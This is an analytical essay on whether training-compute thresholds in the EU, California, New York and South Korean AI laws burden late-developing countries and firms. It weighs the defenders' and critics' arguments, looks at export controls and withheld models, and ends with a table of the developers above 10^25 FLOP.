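# Do frontier-only compute thresholds constrain late-developing countries and firms?

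## What a training-compute threshold is and which laws use one

A training-compute threshold is a rule that applies to an AI model or its developer only if training the model took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union, South Korea, California and New York have each enacted one, with the number set so high that only a handful of leading developers reached it at the time. Such a threshold is called frontier-only because its strictest duties fall on the largest models of the day, known as the frontier.

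Most countries and firms that train models work well below that scale. Latecomers are those that started late and hope to catch up, including state-backed laboratories and start-ups. Defenders of frontier-only thresholds argue that the strictest rules leave latecomers free to build models. Critics expect the thresholds to cover latecomers eventually, either because latecomers' training runs grow or because governments lower the thresholds. They add that controls on chips, rented computing and finished models restrict latecomers regardless of what they have trained.

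### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that most AI chips use. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

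For a language model, the standard estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The active ones are those that take part in processing a given token, which in some designs is a small share of the total. A token is a fragment of text, on average a bit shorter than an English word. The 6 comes from the work that each token causes. When the model makes a prediction, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so the sum is 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

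A hypothetical national laboratory that trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens would use an estimated 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (10^13) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 18% of the European threshold of 10^25 and 1.8% of the 10^26 threshold in the other three laws.

These amounts of compute can be converted into training time on a given set of chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip now several generations old, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. Suppose the laboratory owns 2,000 of them and gets 40% of the rated speed, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. Its training run would then take about 12 weeks. A run of 10^25 FLOP on the same cluster would take 66 weeks, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly 13 years.

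There is no agreed standard for which operations count towards a model's training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a broad body of data, and leave out the fine-tuning that follows. They put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in most cases and 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. Frontier training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so an error of 14% amounts to roughly five weeks of growth. Their argument is weaker now because developers use much more compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training. By contrast, a recital of the EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the total, and the California and New York statutes count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

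### Why legislators chose compute

A regulator who wants to examine dangerous models before release needs a way to identify them early. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its dataset, and the company that supplies the computing can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's secrets.

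Compute also tracks capability, though loosely. A model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law, but its skill at particular tasks improves unevenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Work done after pre-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter. Crossing it would alert the regulator and require the developer to test the model, and the test results would determine which precautions the model needs.

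The reason that matters most for latecomers is cost. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares anyone who cannot pay for a very large training run. In the preamble to SB 53, California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They also warned that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

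### The thresholds now in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first training-compute threshold to take effect. It required companies to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the models' parameters from theft. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in 2025.

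Four laws now contain a threshold, and three of them are in force. New York's begins on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Duties above the line | Start | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its hardware | 2 August 2025 | Covered if they place the model on the EU market |
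| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | All: a transparency report at release; safety-incident reports within 15 days. Large developers also: a public safety framework; summaries of risk assessments, including those on internal use | 1 January 2026 | No exemption, and no clause limiting the law by territory |
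| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same compute and revenue tests as California | Largely as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | 1 January 2027 | Covered if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 FLOP, and state-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights | Identify, assess and mitigate risks over the system's whole life; set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents; submit the results to the science ministry | 22 January 2026, with inspections and fines mostly on hold for at least a year | Covered if their conduct affects the Korean market or users |

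The European threshold is a tenth of the others. It is also a presumption, so a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission may amend the threshold, and lighter duties apply to general-purpose models below it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, a category based on a system's purpose rather than its training compute.

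California and New York have nearly the same statute. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the act into line with SB 53.

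For a latecomer, the revenue test in these two states matters almost as much as the compute threshold. A start-up that trained a model above 10^26 operations but earned less than $500 million would have to publish a short report on each new model and promptly report serious incidents. It would face little punishment, since the civil penalties in AGORA's text of SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. But the test includes affiliates' revenue, so a new laboratory inside a big telecoms or electronics group would count as a large developer from its first model above the compute threshold.

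New York goes somewhat further than California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Its definition of a regulated "person" lists companies, partnerships and "any other nongovernmental organization", so it would probably exclude a foreign ministry that trained its own model but cover a company with state shareholders.

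South Korea's threshold is the narrowest, because a system must meet all three conditions. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists them alongside a rule for firms with no Korean office. Such a firm may have to appoint a local representative if its revenue in the previous year was about $662 million worldwide or about $6.6 million from AI services, or if it averages a million daily users in Korea. This duty does not depend on training compute, so it could apply to a foreign latecomer with a small model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes that Article 4 covers conduct overseas that affects Korean users or the Korean market, perhaps even if the system was never offered for sale there. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $21,000).

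The detailed Korean rules, still a draft in August 2026, would cover any business that makes a "substantial modification" to an AI system and thereby brings it within the law. This directly affects latecomers, many of whom build on open-weight models that someone else has trained and released for download. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a filing from a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objects that such a business would take on every duty for a model whose original training it never saw, while the original developer, still below the threshold, would have none. BSA has an interest in lighter rules, but the problem is real if the draft stands. California's law seems to avoid it by defining a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute on the model. On a plain reading, that excludes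 a firm that uses a little compute to adapt someone else's model.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

As of early December 2026, the federal government has not overridden state AI laws. President Trump signed an executive order on the subject on 11 December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes it as directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a light national standard. The order does not itself override those laws, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

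Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal AI law that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in June. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working on another in September. It would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress could therefore replace the state laws with something stricter. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the November midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state rules in place but says they could lead to a federal standard. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

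### Four meanings of "constrain"

The four laws impose paperwork, testing and precautions. None of them caps the size of a training run or makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval before starting one. People who disagree about whether thresholds constrain latecomers often mean different things by "constrain", and it helps to distinguish four meanings.

- A legal duty today. A developer has already crossed the line and must do what the law demands. The invented laboratory, at 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, has no such duty under any of the thresholds in the table.
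- A duty met later on the way up. The laboratory plans larger models and will reach the line in a few years, or the line will come down to meet it. The prospect may affect its plans and its investors well before then.
- Denial of inputs. Somebody refuses the laboratory chips or rented computing. Export licences work this way, and they can stop a training run of any size.
- Denial of finished models. The laboratory, or the country around it, cannot use the best models that others have built, because a government or the developer withholds them.

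Only the two kinds of duty follow directly from a compute threshold. The two kinds of denial come from access controls, which are rules or company policies on who may obtain chips, computing or models. A government can impose these controls with or without a threshold, so a critic who points to export controls has shown that latecomers face obstacles, but not that thresholds are among them. The defender's claim is also limited, because avoiding the AI Act's strictest duties does little to help a laboratory that cannot buy chips.

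Each kind of constraint also has to pass a counterfactual test, because a rule constrains a developer only if a lack of money, chips or talent would not have stopped it first. A threshold changes nothing for a developer as long as the largest training run it could manage without the rule is below the threshold. With 2,000 A100s, the invented laboratory would need well over a year to reach the European threshold, and no one would plan the 13-year run needed to reach the Korean one, so its budget limits it long before the law does.

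Now suppose that the laboratory's government buys it 40,000 of the same chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take a little over three weeks, and a run of 10^26 about eight months. The laboratory can now cross both thresholds, so it has to consider the cost of complying with the duties alongside the cost of chips and staff. A Korean fine of $21,000 would not change any of its decisions, but a year's delay in reaching the European market might.

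The test is harder to apply to access controls, because the rules themselves can cause the obstacles. A laboratory may have too few chips because its budget is small or because an export licence was never granted. It may also lack funds because investors expect it to be regulated later. To apply the test, one therefore has to find out why a latecomer ran out of chips or funds before it reached a threshold.

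## The case that frontier-only thresholds leave latecomers free

Defenders of frontier-only thresholds think that latecomers run out of money long before they reach one. On this view, the law regulates a few rich companies and leaves start-ups and national laboratories free to build models. Researchers, legislators, at least one leading AI company and the South Korean government have made versions of this argument. Most of them were talking about start-ups in their own countries, so applying their arguments to whole countries trying to catch up requires a further inference.

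### Who makes the case

Heim and Koessler make this case most fully. They argue that a threshold, used as a first filter, screens out the many models that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, which saves work for developers and officials. It should spare start-ups, small businesses and academic researchers. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, takes much the same view in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

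Legislators have said more bluntly that they don't intend to regulate smaller developers. Before SB 53, California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and an industry group backed by Meta and IBM. "We're not looking to cover startups," Wiener replied, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, and he promised to narrow the bill to models that both cost at least $100 million to train and passed 10^26 FLOP. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act also used the $100 million figure. In TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025), Assemblymember Alex Bores said the bill covered only "the absolute largest builders", meaning those that spent over $100 million on a final training run. His co-sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, said that start-ups and academic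 institutions would be exempt, according to The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols*.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 and praised its exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. The law regulates Anthropic, which wanted rivals of its own size to face the same disclosure rules. An incumbent hoping to use regulation against small competitors would have asked for a law without exemptions, so the endorsement is some evidence that the exemptions are real, though it may also have been a way to get the bill passed.

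South Korea is the clearest case of a middle power that holds this view. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the country's science ministry designed the AI Basic Act mainly to help the domestic industry grow. "The goal is not to stop AI development through regulation," said Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible. When the act took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad yet met the criteria for its safety duties. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that officials took the 10^26 FLOP threshold from a US national security memorandum and expected models above it to appear soon. Korea is not yet much of a test of the defenders' claim, because safety duties that apply to no model leave latecomers free by default.

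Other middle powers and developing countries have contributed little to the debate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that research on compute thresholds has centred on American and European rule-making. Much of the reassurance offered to latecomers therefore comes from people in places that are ahead in AI or write the rules.

### The argument in steps

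1. Reaching the threshold is expensive. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the computing bill for a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed that a developer could rent an Nvidia H100 chip for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At the same rate, the invented laboratory's run of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.3 million. The estimates leave out staff and all the experiments that come before the final run, so the true cost of building such a model is a good deal higher. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million.

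2. Whoever can pay for such a run can pay for compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international AI institutions, makes this argument directly: an organisation's capacity to deal with regulators probably grows with its resources, and compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does.

3. The duties are mostly to test, report and secure the model, and no developer has to stop training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as "very light-touch". For developers below the revenue test, the short report on each new model need only give the developer's website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The documentation that developers usually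 publish with a new model can serve as the report.

4. A developer below the threshold owes nothing under the rule. SB 53 did not always offer this protection. Legislators added it late in the bill's passage, when they removed models below the compute threshold from its scope. *SB 53 FAQs*, a defence of an earlier version, makes the same point about open-weight models: small developers who would struggle to pay for compliance "aren't affected at all".

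5. The leaders therefore carry the whole burden. If this affects the distance between them and the latecomers, it should shorten it.

The argument is stronger for the 10^26 threshold than for the European one. A well-funded start-up can afford $7 million, and the European duties are heavier than the Californian ones. Heim and Koessler argue that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, other things being equal, but the EU has combined stricter requirements with a lower one. They still think the AI Act is mostly in line with their advice, partly because a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk.

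European rules also come closer to stopping a developer. Providers can meet the AI Act's requirements by signing a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's safety chapter. A signatory must settle its safety framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market and finish a full risk assessment before release. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. These steps could delay a latecomer with few safety staff by months. The code does allow simpler ways of complying for small and medium-sized companies, including exemptions from some reporting.

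Some threshold bills have also included outright bans on release. SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and Bores described a similar prohibition in the original RAISE Act. So legislators chose to impose light duties in particular laws, and a compute threshold can just as easily trigger severe ones.

Easy compliance weakens the claim that thresholds narrow the leaders' advantage. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If so, the law adds little to the leaders' work and will hardly slow them down. A newcomer that crosses the threshold for the first time has to set up those practices from scratch, so the same duty could be a greater burden for it than for Anthropic. It could at least copy from the safety frameworks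 that SB 53 makes large developers publish. The duties more plausibly leave the gap about as wide as it was.

### What governments might do without thresholds

The best argument for compute thresholds is that the rules they replace could burden every developer. Suppose a government worries that AI models could help someone build a biological weapon, but cannot use compute to decide which developers to regulate. It might require every developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, because nobody can be sure beforehand which models have them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that thorough tests and audits are costly and slow enough to hold back small organisations and academics. Under a compute threshold, a laboratory that falls below it can skip them.

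A much lower threshold, such as 10^23 FLOP, would have a similar effect. Only two models had passed that level in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time the Institute for Law and AI's article came out. The threshold would have covered the hypothetical laboratory, whose training run uses 18 times as much compute. According to the article, a threshold this low isn't needed yet because general-purpose models of that size have not posed extreme risks.

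California's debates suggest that broader rules were a real possibility. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet later raised a related objection to SB 53, asking legislators to regulate according to a model's risk rather than its developer's size. As an example of a small developer with influential and potentially risky models, they cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which is the kind of latecomer that the exemptions protect. If legislators had accepted the objection, SB 53's heavier duties could have reached small firms.

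This comparison holds only for rules about catastrophic risk. Heim and Koessler argue that most AI rules should apply regardless of compute. They would base restrictions on AI in hiring or education on the use, apply copyright and privacy duties to every general-purpose model, and apply ordinary liability law to everyone. The EU and South Korea both have broader rules like these alongside their thresholds. In Korea, a company that offers a generative AI service has to label realistic fake images and video however little compute it used in training. A latecomer there is free of the frontier duties but still has to follow other AI rules.

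### Where the argument could fail

The exemption helps a latecomer only while the threshold is out of its reach. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine learning chips. If that continues, a run of 10^26 FLOP will cost about as much in 2031 as a run of 10^25 did in 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* assumes that governments will raise the threshold over time so that it always covers a small number of systems. Heim and Koessler infer that the European threshold should move with the frontier, because the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. But all the thresholds now in law are fixed numbers that will change only if somebody decides to change them.

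The experts who led drafting of the European safety chapter were already worried about this in 2025. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the code, they urged the European Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest their status, or limit enforcement to risks specific to the frontier.

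New York, meanwhile, has dropped a cost test that would have kept some companies exempt as compute prices fell. Under the test, which Bores and Gounardes described, a company that reached 10^26 operations for less than $100 million would have stayed outside the law. The amended version uses California's compute and revenue tests instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

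A government could also lower the threshold. Some supporters of the exemptions want to keep that option open, including Anthropic, which called 10^26 an "acceptable starting point", warned that some powerful models might fall below it and asked that regulators be able to update the rules. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation, but the final text only has the state's technology department send recommendations to the legislature each year, beginning by 1 January 2027. The Assembly committee thought more efficient training might reduce the compute needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. It noted that the department could propose criteria based on what models can do, which might cover a latecomer regardless of how much compute it used for training.

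Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives a reason governments might want such criteria. Rules based on scale could stay light and focus on big companies because progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, which few companies could afford. If progress comes from other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, more companies may be able to build frontier models. Regulators who relied on scale might then miss dangerous models, or respond with rules that are too broad.

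Lastly, the argument assumes that no other rule keeps latecomers from building large models. Harithas (2025) reads the US chip-export rule of January 2025 as an attempt to keep a middle tier of countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* supports the exemption argument but also suggests that access to the newest AI chips could depend on joining a frontier regulation scheme.

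## The case that latecomers will be bound all the same

Critics accept that the hypothetical laboratory, at 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, has no obligations under today's thresholds, but they doubt that this will last or help much in the meantime. Their doubt that it will last rests on a forecast that latecomers will grow into the thresholds or that governments will lower them. They also complain about access to chips, rented computing and finished models, which is a matter for other legal instruments, and some of what they describe has already happened.

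### Growth towards a fixed line

When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, hardly any model had reached it. A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) listed GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini, and one or two others. Training runs then grew while the threshold stayed the same, and by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 and two had passed 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

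In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in 2024 that any threshold set for the frontier of the day would cover much more of the industry within a few years, because computing gets cheaper so fast. By then, a single rack of Nvidia's newest chips held as much computing power as a building-sized US government supercomputer unveiled two years before. Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models above a fixed threshold to rise every year. If the threshold were instead kept at a tenth of the largest training run so far, their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

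A latecomer can cross a fixed threshold without catching up to the leaders. If the compute used in the invented laboratory's training runs grew fourfold a year, roughly the pace of the frontier, the laboratory would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 15 months and 10^26 in just under three years. The leaders' runs would have grown by about the same factor, so the laboratory would be just as far behind but subject to duties that legislators had designed for the leaders.

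Those duties may also cost it more, relative to its size. "Regulation favours the big players," said Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, according to Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*. He argues that the large American platforms have the lawyers, lobbyists and money to absorb European rules, while start-ups' fixed costs rise much faster. His complaint covers privacy and copyright law as well as the AI Act, so the compute threshold can account for only part of it. In its policy playbook for Europe, Mistral asks for clearer definitions of systemic-risk thresholds and less duplicate reporting, but it doesn't ask the EU to abolish the threshold.

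Other companies have asked for a higher threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, says that 10^25 covers less capable models than the law was meant to cover and recommends 10^26. It also objects to a proposal to add the compute used to modify a model to the compute used for the original. Under that proposal, a small firm that slightly adjusted a model just below 10^25 could become the provider of a systemic-risk model while using very little compute of its own.

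The growth argument depends on governments leaving the threshold unchanged, but the European Commission can raise it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The argument also requires evidence about developers, and most available counts are of models. Thirty models above the threshold might, for example, come from eight leading companies.

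### The downward ratchet

A government might also lower the threshold. Suppose a regulator chose 10^26 FLOP because it feared what models trained with that much compute could do. If better algorithms and data later produce the same abilities with a tenth of the compute, the threshold will miss models the regulator meant to cover. The regulator can lower it, but will soon have to lower it again as algorithms keep improving. A latecomer could then fall under the rule without ever using more compute to train a model.

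Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the Canadian developer Cohere, supplied much of the evidence for the premise. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) showed that small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that Hooker helped build, easily beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Parameter counts are an imperfect guide to compute, since a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. But Hooker also points to better data and training methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given result.

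Hooker concluded that a hard-coded threshold is likely to fail. It selects too many models if set too low and becomes "decorative" if set too high. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to the range of models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures of risk. In *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere likewise asks policymakers to consider dynamic thresholds.

Barnett (2026), who wants strict limits, gives the clearest statement that thresholds have to come down. *The Closing Window*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about how governments could keep the option of halting AI development. It considers an international ban on training runs above a compute threshold. If developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than that, Barnett writes, "the threshold must be lowered". At the low end of the paper's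 estimates, efficiency triples each year. A threshold that began at 10^26 and was lowered to match would reach the invented laboratory's 1.8 × 10^24 in less than four years. The laboratory would then face a ban, which is much harsher than a duty to file reports.

Barnett expects that governments would also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient. These restrictions might slow the ratchet, but they would also hurt latecomers. Hyperdimensional notes that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies under export controls have the most obvious reason to use compute efficiently. Restricting efficiency research would take away their main way of making up for a shortage of chips.

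Defenders of thresholds concede part of this. Heim and Koessler agree that better algorithms are a challenge for compute thresholds, though they see them as natural progress rather than a trick to avoid regulation. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules based on a model's training compute may quickly go out of date, and that it may also be hard to give a regulator the power to update them. It proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead.

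Whether a regulator has to lower the threshold depends on which risks it is worried about. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes absolute from relative capability. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability, so a regulator worried about one particular ability, such as help with building a biological weapon, has to monitor ever smaller training runs. But as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will probably still come from a few developers. A regulator mainly concerned with new abilities in the best models could let the threshold rise.

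In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues against both raising the threshold with the frontier and keeping it at 10^26. Raising it would regulate only the largest firms, and smaller ones would soon reach the same abilities unregulated. Keeping it would eventually put much of the industry under government oversight. Ball would keep reporting requirements for the very largest runs but otherwise stop using compute as a trigger for regulation.

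*Korea's Basic AI Act Risks Stalling the Engine It Seeks to Build* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, makes a similar case about a country trying to catch up. It compares regulating by compute to judging an aeroplane's safety by the size of its fuel tank, and objects that crossing the Korean threshold would automatically make a model high-risk. That objection overstates the rules now in force, which set two further conditions.

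### Chips, computing and models withheld

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied regardless of how much compute anyone had used, so an Indian hospital that had never trained a model lost access on the same terms as an Indian laboratory.

The reaction in India, Anthropic's second-largest market, best shows how this argument looks from a latecomer country. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the ruling party, said "there is simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability" (IANS, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026). Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, called technology "the ultimate weapon" (ChinaTechNews, *'Ultimate weapon...'*, 2026). *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*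 (Stan, 2026) describes calls to adopt open-source and Chinese models, and proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year. The Indian government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*).

Not every Indian commentator wanted a national frontier model. *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) agrees that Washington can now switch powerful AI on and off, but argues that India lacks the computing power and chip industry to compete with the leaders. It recommends that India instead use its market, the largest for AI outside the United States and China, as a bargaining tool.

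Yadav's point about computing power also makes it harder to say how much chip controls hold India back. Under the abandoned US chip-export rule of January 2025, an Indian company with approved status could have acquired the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia H100s by 2027. According to Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, that would have been enough for three clusters the size of xAI's Colossus, then the largest publicly known. The government's IndiaAI mission was aiming for only 10,000 to 18,000 chips nationwide, so the cap would not have constrained those plans. The loss of Fable 5, by contrast, clearly meets the counterfactual test, because Indian customers were already using and paying for Anthropic's models.

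### The ladder

These arguments share a broader accusation, that the leaders are closing off the route by which they rose. The Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang made a similar accusation about trade in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), arguing that nearly all of today's rich countries built up their industries behind tariffs and subsidies, and later urged free trade on everyone else. According to a summary Chang wrote for Foreign Policy In Focus, Britain's average tariff on manufactured goods was 45–55% in 1820, two generations into its Industrial Revolution. By 1875, when its manufacturers led the world, the tariff had fallen to zero, while the American rate was still 40–50%. The title comes from the nineteenth-century economist Friedrich List, who wrote that anyone who reaches the top "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up". In the article *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Chang proposes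 rewriting global rules so that developing countries can make more use of tariffs and subsidies.

The leading AI developers advanced without these duties. OpenAI released GPT-4 before any government had set a training-compute threshold, and Kumar and Manning count about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP that were released before the EU's duties began in August 2025. A latecomer that reaches the same scale in 2027 will have to assess and report on a model that the leaders would regard as old.

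The comparison with tariffs is also weaker because the threshold laws let anyone train a model of any size, and they apply to the leaders' new models too. The rich countries Chang describes, by contrast, pressed poorer ones to give up the policies that had made them rich. A ban on large training runs, or a refusal to sell chips, would fit the accusation much better.

### Whether export controls count against thresholds

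The threshold laws are legally separate from American chip licensing, so a defender can say that critics are blaming the thresholds for the effects of the licences. A foreign laboratory would still be subject to chip licensing if all four threshold laws were repealed.

Critics can reply that the two policies grew from the same idea. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says compute is attractive to regulators because frontier AI needs it and outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny it to others. It adds that the ability to deny compute makes it contested, because some countries already enforce export controls on hardware. The Biden administration used both tools, and its export rule reused the 10^26 figure from its 2023 executive order to define the "controlled models" that faced extra requirements. Under Barnett's plan, a government would have to track chips and move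 large clusters into monitored data centres to enforce the threshold.

Access controls and thresholds can share a rationale without one causing the other. An access control can fairly be counted against thresholds when a threshold triggers it, as in the 2025 export rule, or when a threshold cannot work without it, as in Barnett's plan. The order on Fable 5 meets neither condition. But defenders who say that thresholds leave latecomers "free to build" are describing latecomers' actual position, and any law that stops them from building counts against that claim, whether or not it is tied to a threshold.

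### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute comes down to nine questions.

1. As training runs grow, do latecomers cross the thresholds, or do the same few leaders cross them again and again?
2. How close are sovereign AI programs to 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP? If money and chips stop them well short, the growth argument does not yet apply to them.
3. Do better algorithms make small training runs dangerous quickly enough to force thresholds down, or do they mostly help the leaders move further ahead?
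4. When governments have changed a threshold, have they raised it or lowered it?
5. Several proposed treaties would prohibit training runs below the current frontier. Would they bind countries that have never trained a frontier model?
6. Do chip export licences hold back countries that train nothing near the frontier, or would those countries have bought few chips anyway?
7. Can a latecomer rent from abroad the computing it cannot buy, once cloud companies have to check their customers?
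8. How much does a country lose when a government or a developer withholds a finished model, and how far can open-weight models replace it?
9. Could a differently designed threshold, such as one that rises with the largest training run, spare latecomers without exempting dangerous models?

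## Which developers the thresholds catch as training runs grow

By mid-2025, twelve developers had disclosed at least one model at or above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the training compute of published models, lists 33 such models. Only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California, New York and South Korea.

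| Country | Developers (models) | Models at or above 10^25 FLOP | Of these, above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 | 2 |
| China | Zhipu (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 | 0 |
| France | Mistral (2) | 2 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 | 0 |

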